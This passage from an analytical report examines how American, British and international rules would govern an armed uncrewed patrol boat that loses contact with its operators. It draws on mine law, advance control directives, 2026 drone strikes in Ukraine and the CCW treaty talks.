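The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. In 2012 the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, and it could not remove the legal review. Now any one of four officials may request one. The waiver clause no longer mentions the legal review, but a separate paragraph still requires one for every weapon of this kind. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for the 2026 financial year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

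It is hard to judge how strict the review is. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons. One candidate for review is Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, which resemble the patrol boat. Just Security mentions it as a project that could eventually become fully autonomous.

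### A missile, a drone and a crewed boat

A weapon that intercepts a missile flying at the patrol boat is exempt from senior approval if the link to the operators works. Without the link, the same weapon needs that approval. The reviewers would have good reasons to give it, but they would need evidence that the software won't mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot missile system's software did.

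An armed drone is also a materiel target, so the exemption covers a weapon that shoots at one while the link to the operator is working, arguably even if the drone has only been circling. If that link is lost, the weapon needs approval again.

The limit to materiel targets offers the least protection to the craft with six people aboard. Scharre explains that "materiel" is the military's word for equipment as opposed to people, and his examples of permitted targets include aircraft and vehicles. He does not say that they must be empty, and warship defences have long been able to shoot at piloted aircraft. So a weapon that aims at the craft's hull probably counts as attacking materiel, even though it may drown everyone inside. If it aims at the gunner, its target is a person, so it needs senior approval whether or not the link works.

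On this reading, the navy would not need senior review to field a weapon for sinking the craft while the link is up. Sinking the craft before it attacked might still be unlawful under the peacetime rules of self-defence, because the exemption determines only which officials have to approve the weapon.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review to keep up with AI. The update is supposed to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

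The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by the beginning of December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Pentagon wants a new headquarters for its drones and robots to begin operating by October 2027, and mentioned no new directive. The department could have issued one quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April, but a law described by the Congressional Research Service would have required it to tell the defence committees of Congress within 30 days. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to American policy.

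The targeting doctrine may indicate where the policy is going. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine as saying that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If the official meant this to cover all weapons, it is stricter than the directive, which has allowed supervised weapons to select targets since 2012.

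Reviewers have to check that a weapon's AI is consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI, but government auditors found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The office in charge had filled three of its ten positions in February.

### Tighter definitions or a law

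Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He also warned that foreign adversaries could deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating systems that the military had fielded too quickly, which is a realistic fear for a vehicle that may fire when its sensors register an attack.

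Just Security proposes tightening the definitions, especially that of a "specific target group". The 2023 directive explains the term with examples such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, and excludes general classes such as a model of tank. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones search the area for tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected.

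This matters more when the link is down, because nobody can confirm which tanks are which. A loose definition would let a navy select "the vessels in this strait", lose contact with its boat, and still call the boat semi-autonomous. The directive could rule this out by requiring the vehicle to have tracked each target continuously since the operator chose it, and to hold fire if it lost track. That would prevent some legitimate shots, since smoke or a wave can hide a target for a few seconds.

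In 2016 American diplomats at the United Nations defended the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. That is a fair reason to leave a general principle open, but a less convincing one for a term that decides whether a weapon needs senior review. If that term is left open, the people who want to avoid the review will choose how to interpret it.

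Even with better definitions, the department could still rewrite the policy or waive the review. Congress could instead require a minimum level of human involvement by law. The question became more pressing in early 2026, when the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic for refusing contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. A Senate panel has since approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, though a panel's approval does not make them law.

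The case against a statutory minimum is partly about competition. American officials have said they may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if their rivals do, and Congress is slower than the Pentagon at correcting a rule that turns out badly. The law would also be hard to draft. A law requiring a person to approve every target would prohibit the automatic guns that defend crewed ships from missiles, and would let an enemy disarm any uncrewed vehicle by jamming it. If the law instead accepted limits that somebody had set weeks before, it would hardly constrain the patrol boat.

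A narrower law could avoid most of this. It could require a person to approve any attack on a crewed vessel or aircraft by a vehicle defending only itself, without restricting missile defence. An enemy who jammed the boat would then have a chance to sink it without being shot at, but crewed ships and sailors on the boat's own side would be no less safe. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to make an exception for protecting people nearby.

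### The British position

Britain relies on a more general standard. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. It called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean that people supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting the limits within which it operates.

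The patrol boat could satisfy the second version of this standard after losing its link. British policy therefore avoids the American difficulty over supervision, because it does not depend on whether an operator can intervene at the time. But it gives much less guidance, so officials would have to decide for themselves whether limits set in port a week earlier were appropriate for a craft with six people aboard.

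In 2026 the British armed forces minister spoke of removing the human when necessary. His remark does not by itself replace the written policy, and the two are compatible if he meant removing the person who approves each shot while someone else still sets the limits. Much then depends on how carefully those limits are set and whether they still fit the situation when the boat has to act on them.

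## Orders given before the link is lost

British policy and American senior review could both allow a weapon to fight on its own if people have set suitable limits beforehand. Governments first agreed on such limits for a much simpler weapon, the sea mine.

### The one-hour rule for drifting mines

A contact mine explodes when a ship hits it, whoever owns the ship. *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) traces the eighth Hague Convention of 1907 to the unrestricted use of these mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. According to the convention's preamble, governments could not ban the mines, so they restricted their use to protect peaceful shipping.

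The text on the U.S. State Department's history website requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. These rules limit the weapons by time, place and number of attempts. None of the limits depends on a signal from the weapon's owner, so they are a useful model for a vehicle that has lost its link.

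The convention itself doesn't bind the patrol boat. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty, it strictly covers only automatic contact mines, which leaves out modern mines that sense a ship without touching it. The study adds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it has influenced customary law. (It applies only if every state in the war is a party.)

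It is also unsettled whether such a boat is a ship or a weapon. Nasu and Letts, quoted in Defense.info's *The Coming of Unmanned Vessels to Maritime Warfare*, say the role of the law on mines is unsettled too. They concentrate on craft that can steer themselves to a target and blow up, much like torpedoes, whereas the patrol boat is supposed to return. If it isn't a warship, they say, it could use force on its own only in self-defence, even in wartime, unless a warship had launched it and kept enough control over it.

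The reason for the one-hour rule on drifting mines applies only partly to the boat. A drifting mine endangers everyone for as long as it works. The boat can distinguish a ferry from a missile and move away from shipping, so a one-hour limit on all its defences would be too strict. There is little reason to switch off its missile interceptors after an hour, for example. But its sensors can't detect what the crew of an approaching craft intends, or whether the two governments have made peace since the link was lost.

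A mine can be made "harmless" by shutting it down completely, but a boat with its engine and lights off is a hazard to other ships and easy to steal. The boat should instead lock its weapons and keep everything else running.

### What the boat does when contact ends

Shutting down completely is therefore a poor setting for the boat. Waiting in place makes sense if a storm has interrupted the signal, but a boat that circles inside a jammed area will stay out of contact for as long as the enemy keeps jamming. Continuing the patrol keeps an armed boat among people its owners can't warn it about. Returning to base restores contact, but it ends the patrol, and an enemy who knows the route can ambush the boat.

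In "Commander's Intent for Machines", an essay in the Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025), Matthew Corbett proposes loading the key tasks from a commander's intent into a drone before launch. Commander's intent is the army practice of telling subordinates what result the commander wants and which key tasks they must perform, so that they can adapt if they lose contact.

In his example, a ground unit sends small drones to look for certain enemy weapons in several areas, and jamming cuts them off from their operators. Each drone then falls back on its key tasks and never uses its own weapon. It visits the areas in order and compares its camera images with a list of targets. If it finds a match, it estimates the target's position, if necessary without satellite navigation. It then flies back towards the place where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until it can report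 what it found and receive new orders.

Corbett relies mostly on the key tasks in a commander's intent, because they are the easiest part to turn into machine instructions, and he recommends "specific, close-ended tasks". The term "commander's intent" implies more than a list of tasks. A lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge until a convoy crosses can work out that he may leave if the convoy takes another road. Close-ended tasks are safer for an armed machine, but they leave out much of what helps people cope with surprises. Corbett leaves lethal force to existing policy, so his proposal does not settle whether a drone may shoot to save itself. He also says that the necessary technology exists only in pieces, which no single military system yet combines.

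Returning for instructions, as his drone does, would also suit the patrol boat. If the boat detects something suspicious twenty miles away, it can withdraw towards where it can regain contact and let a person decide. This doesn't help against a craft two miles away approaching at forty knots, which will arrive in three minutes.

A reasonable setting would have the boat carry on for a few minutes, since links often drop for harmless reasons. It would then head for the last place where the link worked, and go home if contact hasn't returned by a fixed time. The machine gun should lock as soon as the link drops, because only an operator should be able to fire it. The commander still has to decide what else the boat may do while it is out of contact.

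### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes recording such decisions in a document she calls an advance control directive. It states what an autonomous system may and may not do while nobody can intervene. She has in mind machines that are out of contact, machines that act too fast for people to follow, and machines so slow that people stop paying attention.

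The commander first plans with lawyers, simulation experts, decision scientists, engineers and people with operational experience. They simulate scenarios, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that a person can follow each decision. Existing military wargames can delay messages and corrupt sensor readings, so the team could use them to test a plan against jamming. The commander then prepares and signs the directive. Devitt suggests that more senior commanders should understand at least its main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility.

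She lists nine kinds of content for the directive and leaves the details to each state. The directive describes the vehicle, the conditions it can operate in and the missions it may carry out. It sets out the legal obligations and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk. It makes the manufacturer responsible for the functions it designed and the commander responsible for the behaviour he or she authorised. It also covers safety procedures, recovery of a damaged vehicle, and records. When contact returns, the vehicle gives the commander a record of what it did.

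None of the nine headings is about self-defence, but the one on the commander's attitude to risk would cover much of it. Devitt notes that a close view of an enemy may be worth the loss of a small drone. She also wants commanders to plan for inaction. Her example is an autonomous vessel that could help a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard, but would give away its position by doing so. The patrol boat needs an entry for this too, because a craft that heads straight for it may be asking for help.

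Devitt models these orders on advance care directives, which patients began using in the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later could not speak for themselves. Like the patient, the commander decides while there is time to think, and others act on that decision when the commander can't be consulted. Devitt also takes from medicine the idea that a directive's weight depends on how it was made. It carries more weight after long conversations with well-informed doctors than after a single chat, and misleading information undermines it. She warns against decisions made through a "box ticking ritual", which is a fair worry about the tick-box procedure that Arkin and colleagues proposed.

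She acknowledges a lot of evidence that advance care directives do little to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. She hopes that machines will be easier to plan for, since their owners can restrict them to a few functions. She also concedes that commanders, unlike patients, are not risking their own bodies, though they do risk legal blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having been responsible for something wrong.

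A more serious difference is that patients make decisions about their own bodies, while the commander's order affects people in the approaching craft who have not agreed to it. The case for obeying a patient's wishes therefore doesn't support obeying the order. A doctor or relative at the bedside may also notice that a medical directive doesn't fit the situation, but the boat has only software to apply the order.

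The directive is meant to keep a particular person responsible. Devitt says moral responsibility requires the freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances, and the ability to act. She considers sharing responsibility across a team, but insists on tying the use of force to specific people, because force in war is a political act and other states need to know who is responsible for it. An officer whose name will be on the order also has a good reason to reject a vague entry.

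But superiors could also use that signature to blame an officer who had little choice. On Devitt's account, a commander who signed under pressure or with partial information isn't fully morally responsible. That gives some protection against unfair blame, but it also means the signature alone doesn't prove that the right person is responsible.

### What the orders could permit

Devitt does not provide a finished directive for an armed vessel, so the table below shows what one might contain for the patrol boat in a peacetime crisis. In this example, the boat patrols a square with sides of 20 nautical miles, carries six interceptors, and is authorised to use them for twelve hours after the last verified message.

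| Event | Permitted with a link | Permitted without a link | Limits without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast approach | The operator questions and warns the craft, or steers away | The boat warns by loudspeaker and lights, and steers away | No shots; the boat stays in its area unless it is heading for its link or home |
| Radar lock | The operator may also order chaff or jamming, or fire if the rules of engagement allow it | The boat steers away and releases chaff | No shots; chaff only, at any time |
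| Boarding | The operator talks to the boarders, and may lock the weapons and erase the codes | The boat plays a warning, locks its weapons and erases its codes | No shots; the boat may not sink itself with people aboard |
| Missile launch | Interceptors fire at the missile under supervision; the operator decides what to do about the launcher | Interceptors fire at the missile; nothing fires at the launcher | Patrol area only; twelve hours; objects too small or fast to carry a person; two shots per missile and four in all |
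| Gunfire | The operator may return fire if it is necessary and proportionate | The boat runs, and erases its codes if it can't get away | No shots, at any time or place |

The table shows who may decide whether to shoot. An operator with authority to shoot may still have good reasons not to. Without a link, the boat may shoot only at missiles.

The cap of four interceptors guards against faulty software. If a sensor keeps reporting missiles that aren't there, the boat wastes four interceptors and keeps two. If the software mistakes crewed aircraft for missiles, as the Patriot's did, the cap also limits how many the boat can shoot at.

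The area and time limits depend on each other, because an enemy who jams the radio may jam satellite navigation too. Suppose the error in the boat's backup navigation grows by a mile an hour. Even if the boat starts at the centre of its area, ten miles from the nearest edge, it may be outside after ten hours. Its authority should end at that point, unless it can fix its position some other way, for example by recognising a lighthouse.

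If the boat is guarding a troop transport, the commander could add an entry letting the boat fire at a craft that is shooting at the transport. Firing could kill people, so this entry should expire before any other, perhaps after an hour, as the drifting mine does. It should apply only while the boat can detect the transport with its own sensors. The gun would also need an exception to the rule that it locks.

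The software that detects missiles should not be the only thing enforcing these limits. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a system they designed that puts such limits on a separate chip. A planner pairs paragraphs of the mission order with rules that a computer can check. The chip tests each action against those rules before the vehicle carries it out and blocks any that break them, with or without a link. Their worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

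On the patrol boat, such a chip could reliably check the time and count the shots, but it would be much less useful for checking the target. If the main sensors misidentify an aircraft as a missile and the chip relies on the same data, it will allow the shot.

### An attack that nobody foresaw

Suppose the commander had been less cautious and signed an entry that let the boat return fire at any craft shooting at it. Hours after the link fails, a coastguard cutter chasing smugglers fires across their bow, and a few rounds hit the patrol boat. The software detects gunfire from a vessel and shoots back. Nobody has judged whether these particular shots warranted return fire, because the commander made only a general judgement about gunfire in advance.

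The commander might still be legally responsible. Blycha and colleagues, writing mainly about civil liability, point out that the legal test is whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would come about. An armed boat shooting the wrong people is a foreseeable kind of harm. But people can be liable for harm they did not choose, as dog owners often are for bites, so holding the commander responsible afterwards does not show that anybody exercised judgement about the target.

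Devitt sets a higher standard for moral responsibility, under which people are not responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. If an attack is unlike anything the commander considered, then by that standard the directive can't provide the responsible decision it was meant to provide, and the boat should not use lethal force on the basis of that directive.

A supporter of directives could reply that a commander can expect surprises and decide in advance what should happen then. "If no entry clearly applies, hold fire" is a deliberate decision about unforeseen events. This is a good reply when the default is to hold fire, but it fails if the default is to let the software do whatever seems best, because the commander has then handed over the decision.

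Even a cautious default works only if the software detects that the situation is unusual. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck, when someone has set out cardboard wheels to fool it. She compares getting AI to recognise when it is unreliable to the frame problem, an old puzzle about how a machine can determine which facts are relevant, and says it may have no solution. In the coastguard example, the gunfire was real, so nothing would have led the software to classify the situation as unusual.

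The safest orders therefore authorise only actions that do little harm if the situation is not what it seems. Shooting at missiles usually qualifies, but returning fire at a crewed vessel does not.

Devitt's best argument for deciding early is that people often decide badly on the spot, when they are tired, overloaded or facing something they never trained for. The captain of the Vincennes had to decide whether to fire on Flight 655 in the middle of a gunfight. A commander with a week, a lawyer and a simulator will probably write a better general rule than that captain could have. But the commander will know less about a particular craft than someone who can see it. Devitt also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan nearly led the British to disaster.

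People may also spend less time thinking carefully about each directive as they gain practice. Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to be laborious, and later ones to draw on a library of earlier documents. That is efficient, but people could easily copy the previous directive and change only the date.

### Expiry and recall

The boat's authority to fire its interceptors ends when the boat leaves its area, runs out of time or uses up its permitted shots. Its owners may want to end that authority sooner, perhaps because the two governments have settled their dispute, but they can't tell the boat if it is jammed. In the system that Blycha and colleagues describe, a cancellation takes effect only if the message gets through. Otherwise the vehicle keeps its authority until it reaches the limits set in advance.

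The owners therefore have to rely heavily on expiry in place of a recall. If they stop sending renewals, the boat's authority will lapse without any message, within twelve hours under the twelve-hour limit. A shorter limit would end it sooner but, as with Leys's 72-hour timer, would also let an enemy disarm the boat with less jamming. The boat should measure the time with its own clock, because an enemy who fakes satellite signals can also fake the time they carry.

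The owners could get a message through more slowly by using the kind of backup radio Leys suggests, waiting for the boat to come back into range, or sending a ship or aircraft to flash a coded light at it. As with Leys's switch between war and peace, an order to lock the interceptors could need weaker proof of origin than an order to unlock them. An order to sail somewhere needs strong proof, because an enemy could use a fake order to capture the boat.

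The officer who signed the directive may also leave the post before the boat returns. Blycha and colleagues propose recording the transfer of accountability to a successor. That keeps a named person in charge, but the successor can't change the boat's orders until the link returns. The successor should at least have the right to stop the renewals.

### Trials in 2026

Some of the technology already works outside simulations. *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a Swedish demonstration in early 2026 by the AI company Scaleout Systems and the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. A drone searched for targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds, and the drone did all the processing on board.

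*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a test in which people set the mission's limits beforehand, and stresses that the drone relied on a map a person had drawn. The test is decent evidence that a small drone can find a target within such limits. It did not test self-defence, and it is weak evidence about how a drone would act after losing its link, because a pilot was standing by to take over.

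Scaleout did cut the link in a second Swedish test, which it described in June. According to Tom's Hardware, the company first degraded and then cut the connection to a computer on the ground in Uppsala. The computer went on analysing images at full speed and stored what it detected. When the connection returned, the computer sent a signal that it was still running, then urgent alerts, and later the routine data. The patrol boat would need to report in a similar order, so that its owners learned at once if it had fired.

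The computer also kept learning while it was offline. That may be useful for surveillance, but it is a bad idea for a weapon operating under a directive, because the software on board would no longer be exactly what the commander had approved. Blycha and colleagues treat an unauthorised change of this kind as a reason to withdraw a system's authority.

Neither test involved an enemy trying to provoke the machine into shooting. The company, which has an interest in selling the technology, published the results itself.

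### Whether the enemy chooses the rules

If the boat has one set of rules for when it has a link and another for when it doesn't, an enemy with a jammer can choose which set applies. How much this matters depends on which set is more permissive. Suppose the boat may return fire on its own only when it is out of contact, because no operator can then give approval. An enemy who wants an incident could jam the link and arrange for someone else's vessel to fire near the boat, so that the boat fires back at that vessel.

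The table avoids this because losing the link never gives the boat a new permission. The software may fire interceptors whether or not the link is working. Only the operator may decide to shoot at people, so an enemy who jams the link can stop the boat's gun from firing but cannot make it fire.

If a boat can't shoot back at its attackers once it has lost its link, every attacker will probably begin by jamming it, as an advocate of a more aggressive boat would point out. The owners can make jamming harder, for example by using a nearby ship to relay messages, and the interceptors will still work for several hours. But the boat will be easier to rob or sink than one that shoots back, and its owners have to decide before it sails whether they are willing to lose it.

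An enemy might also jam the link on and off, hoping to exploit the moment when the boat changes from one set of rules to the other. The boat should lock its gun as soon as contact fails, even if an operator has just ordered it to fire. It should unlock the gun only after the operator has seen a current picture of the surroundings and given the order again, because by then the target may have turned away or its crew may be in the water.

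## The drone without a radio link at Zaporizhzhia and the treaty talks

The example orders for the patrol boat let it shoot only at missiles after it loses its link. Russia appears to have sent out drones with no radio link and much looser instructions. On 6 July 2026, one of them killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Four months later, governments meeting in Geneva could not agree to negotiate binding rules for such weapons.

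### The strike of 6 July

Most of what is public comes from a New York Times investigation of 24 August, which other outlets have summarised. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones, none of them transmitting radio signals, towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. As one approached, its software selected a target, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed and hit a block of flats where people had taken shelter. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

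Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the wreckage of these drones contained video cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orins, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for reaching an operator. The reporters photographed the computers in two wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photograph was its own. The remaining claims come from Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them. They said that the computer was not encrypted, that it held images of the terrain for navigation, and that its code showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise.

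Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that both photographed wrecks are drones that failed to explode in earlier attacks, so neither is the one that killed the three civilians. It isn't clear whether the unencrypted computer came from the fatal drone or another one in the same campaign.

Rzeczpospolita also points out that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have been following a programmed route. The drone hit a wall on the way to a petrol station, which a programmed route would explain just as well. The case for autonomous targeting therefore depends mostly on the code, and the public has only the Ukrainian specialists' description of it. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, but in Rzeczpospolita's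 version she made that conditional on the findings holding up. There is fairly good evidence that Russia is flying drones able to choose targets without a link, but weaker evidence that this drone was doing so when it hit the wall.

Accounts also differ on how much the operators decided in advance. Hindustan Times reports that they sent the drone to an area without designating a target. In Meduza's summary, an operator programs the drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, and the software then picks what to hit there. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert, calls the strike partially autonomous. If the operators chose that petrol station and the software chose only which part of it to hit, the drone resembles the Ukrainian ones in Operation Spiderweb, whose operators had selected the target groups. But no person chose the target if the drone would have attacked any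 propane tank it came across.

### Guidance after jamming, and the test near Bakhmut

Both armies routinely use a more limited form of guidance to get round jamming. An operator selects a target through the drone's camera, and software steers the drone for the last few seconds even if the link fails. McAuliffe describes a Ukrainian drone that hit a Russian tank this way in November 2025. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones that had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry said a human decides whether to use the technology.

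The operator has usually made a judgement only seconds before such a drone strikes. Somebody may have surrendered or walked into the drone's path since, but most of what the operator saw has not changed. The patrol boat, however, may have been out of contact for hours when the craft appears, in which case no operator has seen the craft.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim, made public in June, that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports that the test involved ten drones and killed at least two soldiers. He quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

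Small Wars Journal treats the claim as unconfirmed. McAuliffe notes reports that the drones were pre-programmed, which raises doubts about whether they selected their own targets. If Kokhanovskyy's description is right, people had already decided that everyone in the chosen area was a target, which left very little of the targeting decision to the software.

All of these were attacks, not self-defence. The drones searched for targets and destroyed themselves in the attack, so there was no vehicle left to protect. Ukraine's armed sea drones, by contrast, shot at aircraft that were hunting them.

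### What recognising an object leaves out

These cases show that armed forces already use vehicles that can apply force without a link. If the Ukrainian findings are correct, Russia has done so repeatedly. McAuliffe reports that late-2025 versions of another Russian drone, the V2U, had no equipment for outside communication. Ukraine has been testing autonomous weapons in occupied Crimea. Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* reports that the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said these weapons had attacked fuel stores and military equipment without killing any civilians. Such systems are still a small share of the millions of drones in the war, but the computer for one costs a few hundred dollars, so its price won't keep anyone from building more.

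The cases provide much less evidence about whether a vehicle could defend itself. The software in the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently had to determine whether its camera showed a propane tank. The patrol boat has to determine whether six people intend to attack it. Software could not determine that from a picture, even if it correctly identified every type of naval craft.

Recognising a missile is mostly enough to identify an attack, because a missile flying at the boat has hardly any innocent explanation. A drone is an intermediate case, because it may be diving on the boat or only filming it. Its course may show which, but its shape doesn't. A mistake would at least destroy only a machine, provided that the software can tell a drone from a small crewed aircraft.

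Correct recognition also doesn't make an attack lawful. Local officials told reporters that the Russian drones were aimed at petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. A petrol station that serves only civilians is not a lawful target. People chose petrol stations as a target category before the launch, and they are responsible for that choice.

The three people in Zaporizhzhia died because the drone hit a building in its way, and better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them. The patrol boat's interceptors carry a similar risk, because one that misses the incoming missile will come down somewhere else. The 1907 rule that a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed would be a good rule for interceptors too.

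### The text that governments agreed in September

Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations framework that bans or restricts weapons thought to be indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting elements of a possible agreement, which it adopted overnight on 4–5 September 2026. The group's chair summarises the result in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week. The non-binding text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirms that the law of war applies, requires control and human judgement, and lists ways to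 reduce risk.

The final negotiations weakened the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethics, and to the design and development of weapons. The loss of the references to predictability and reliability matters most for vehicles without a link, because no operator can step in when one does something unexpected.

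The drafters also narrowed the text from international law in general to the law of war. This makes it much less relevant to the patrol boat, which is in a peacetime crisis. Whether the boat may fire before there is a war depends on the United Nations Charter and the rules on unit self-defence, which the text does not cover.

An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows in more detail how such rules could apply to an isolated vehicle in wartime, though delegations later changed the wording. It covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. It also covers weapons that damage only objects. The patrol boat's missile interceptors would therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon system when they fire without an operator, although the draft leaves room to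 exclude some types of system later.

That would not prohibit the interceptors. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should achieve by measures such as limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The example orders for the patrol boat set the same kinds of limit. Under the draft, weapons should also be capable of timely deactivation "and/or" have a way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. The "or" is crucial for a jammed vehicle, because an onboard timer can switch it off when nobody outside can.

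Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the September text for relying on advance control in this way. Once a drone is jammed, he argues, only what people did before launch is relevant to liability, and those people never saw the actual target. International criminal law usually requires intent, so a court may be unable to convict a commander whose weapon kills people in a way nobody foresaw. This is a strong argument about criminal punishment, but a weaker argument that nobody is responsible, since the state still has to answer for what its weapons do.

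He also goes too far in claiming that nobody can check what a jammed drone saw or targeted, even after a strike. The Ukrainian specialists apparently learned a good deal from an unencrypted computer, but only because Russia had left it unprotected and some of the drones had failed to explode.

### What the Red Cross would add

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants stricter rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published shortly before the September session, proposes two additions that concern what a vehicle cut off from its operator may shoot at.

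One proposal is a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, partly because a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also worries that the weapons would spread to police and security forces, which human rights law allows to use force only when it is absolutely necessary.

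Under the ban, no state could develop or use a gun that fires when it detects somebody climbing aboard the patrol boat, because the presence of a person triggers it. The ban might also cover the pain beam in Canning's slides if software controlled it, because the December draft includes weapons used only to injure.

The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or intended purpose, and they can lose that status quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to civilian use. This reasoning applies especially to vehicles that have lost contact with their operators, since their orders may be hours or days old.

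But neither addition protects the six people in the craft if it belongs to an enemy navy. A naval craft is military by nature, and software that recognises its hull is triggered by the craft rather than the people inside. In wartime, an isolated vehicle could therefore sink it under the ICRC's rules, though it could not aim at the gunner. If the craft were a fishing boat with a machine gun bolted to the deck, it would be military at most by use, and the vehicle would have to leave it alone even if the gun were just as dangerous. The rule is a sensible way to protect civilians, but it does not depend on how threatening a vessel is.

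The table compares what each position would allow an isolated vehicle to do in wartime. The first row describes the December draft, and the last describes Russia's view that existing law is enough.

| Position | Missile | Military drone | Crewed craft | Exception for self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE on LAWS | Allowed within preset limits | Allowed within preset limits | Allowed within preset limits if it is a lawful target | None |
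| ICRC | Allowed | Allowed; a converted civilian drone probably not | Enemy warship allowed; armed civilian vessel not; people never as targets | None |
| Existing law only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if it is a lawful target | None needed against a lawful target |

The law of war applies the same rules to violence in attack and in defence, which helps explain the last column. A text confined to that law has little reason to treat defensive fire separately. But a rule that treats a missile interceptor and a weapon for hunting warships alike gives states that want the interceptor a reason to resist strict limits on both.

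Türkiye came closest to raising the issue. Its delegate said that one of the September text's paragraphs on human control does not rule out autonomous functions that a person has authorised in advance, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. This is only Türkiye's interpretation of a non-binding text. If other states accepted it, the text would permit orders like those for the patrol boat, but "self-protection" could mean anything from turning away to sinking a crewed ship.

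### The states that oppose a treaty

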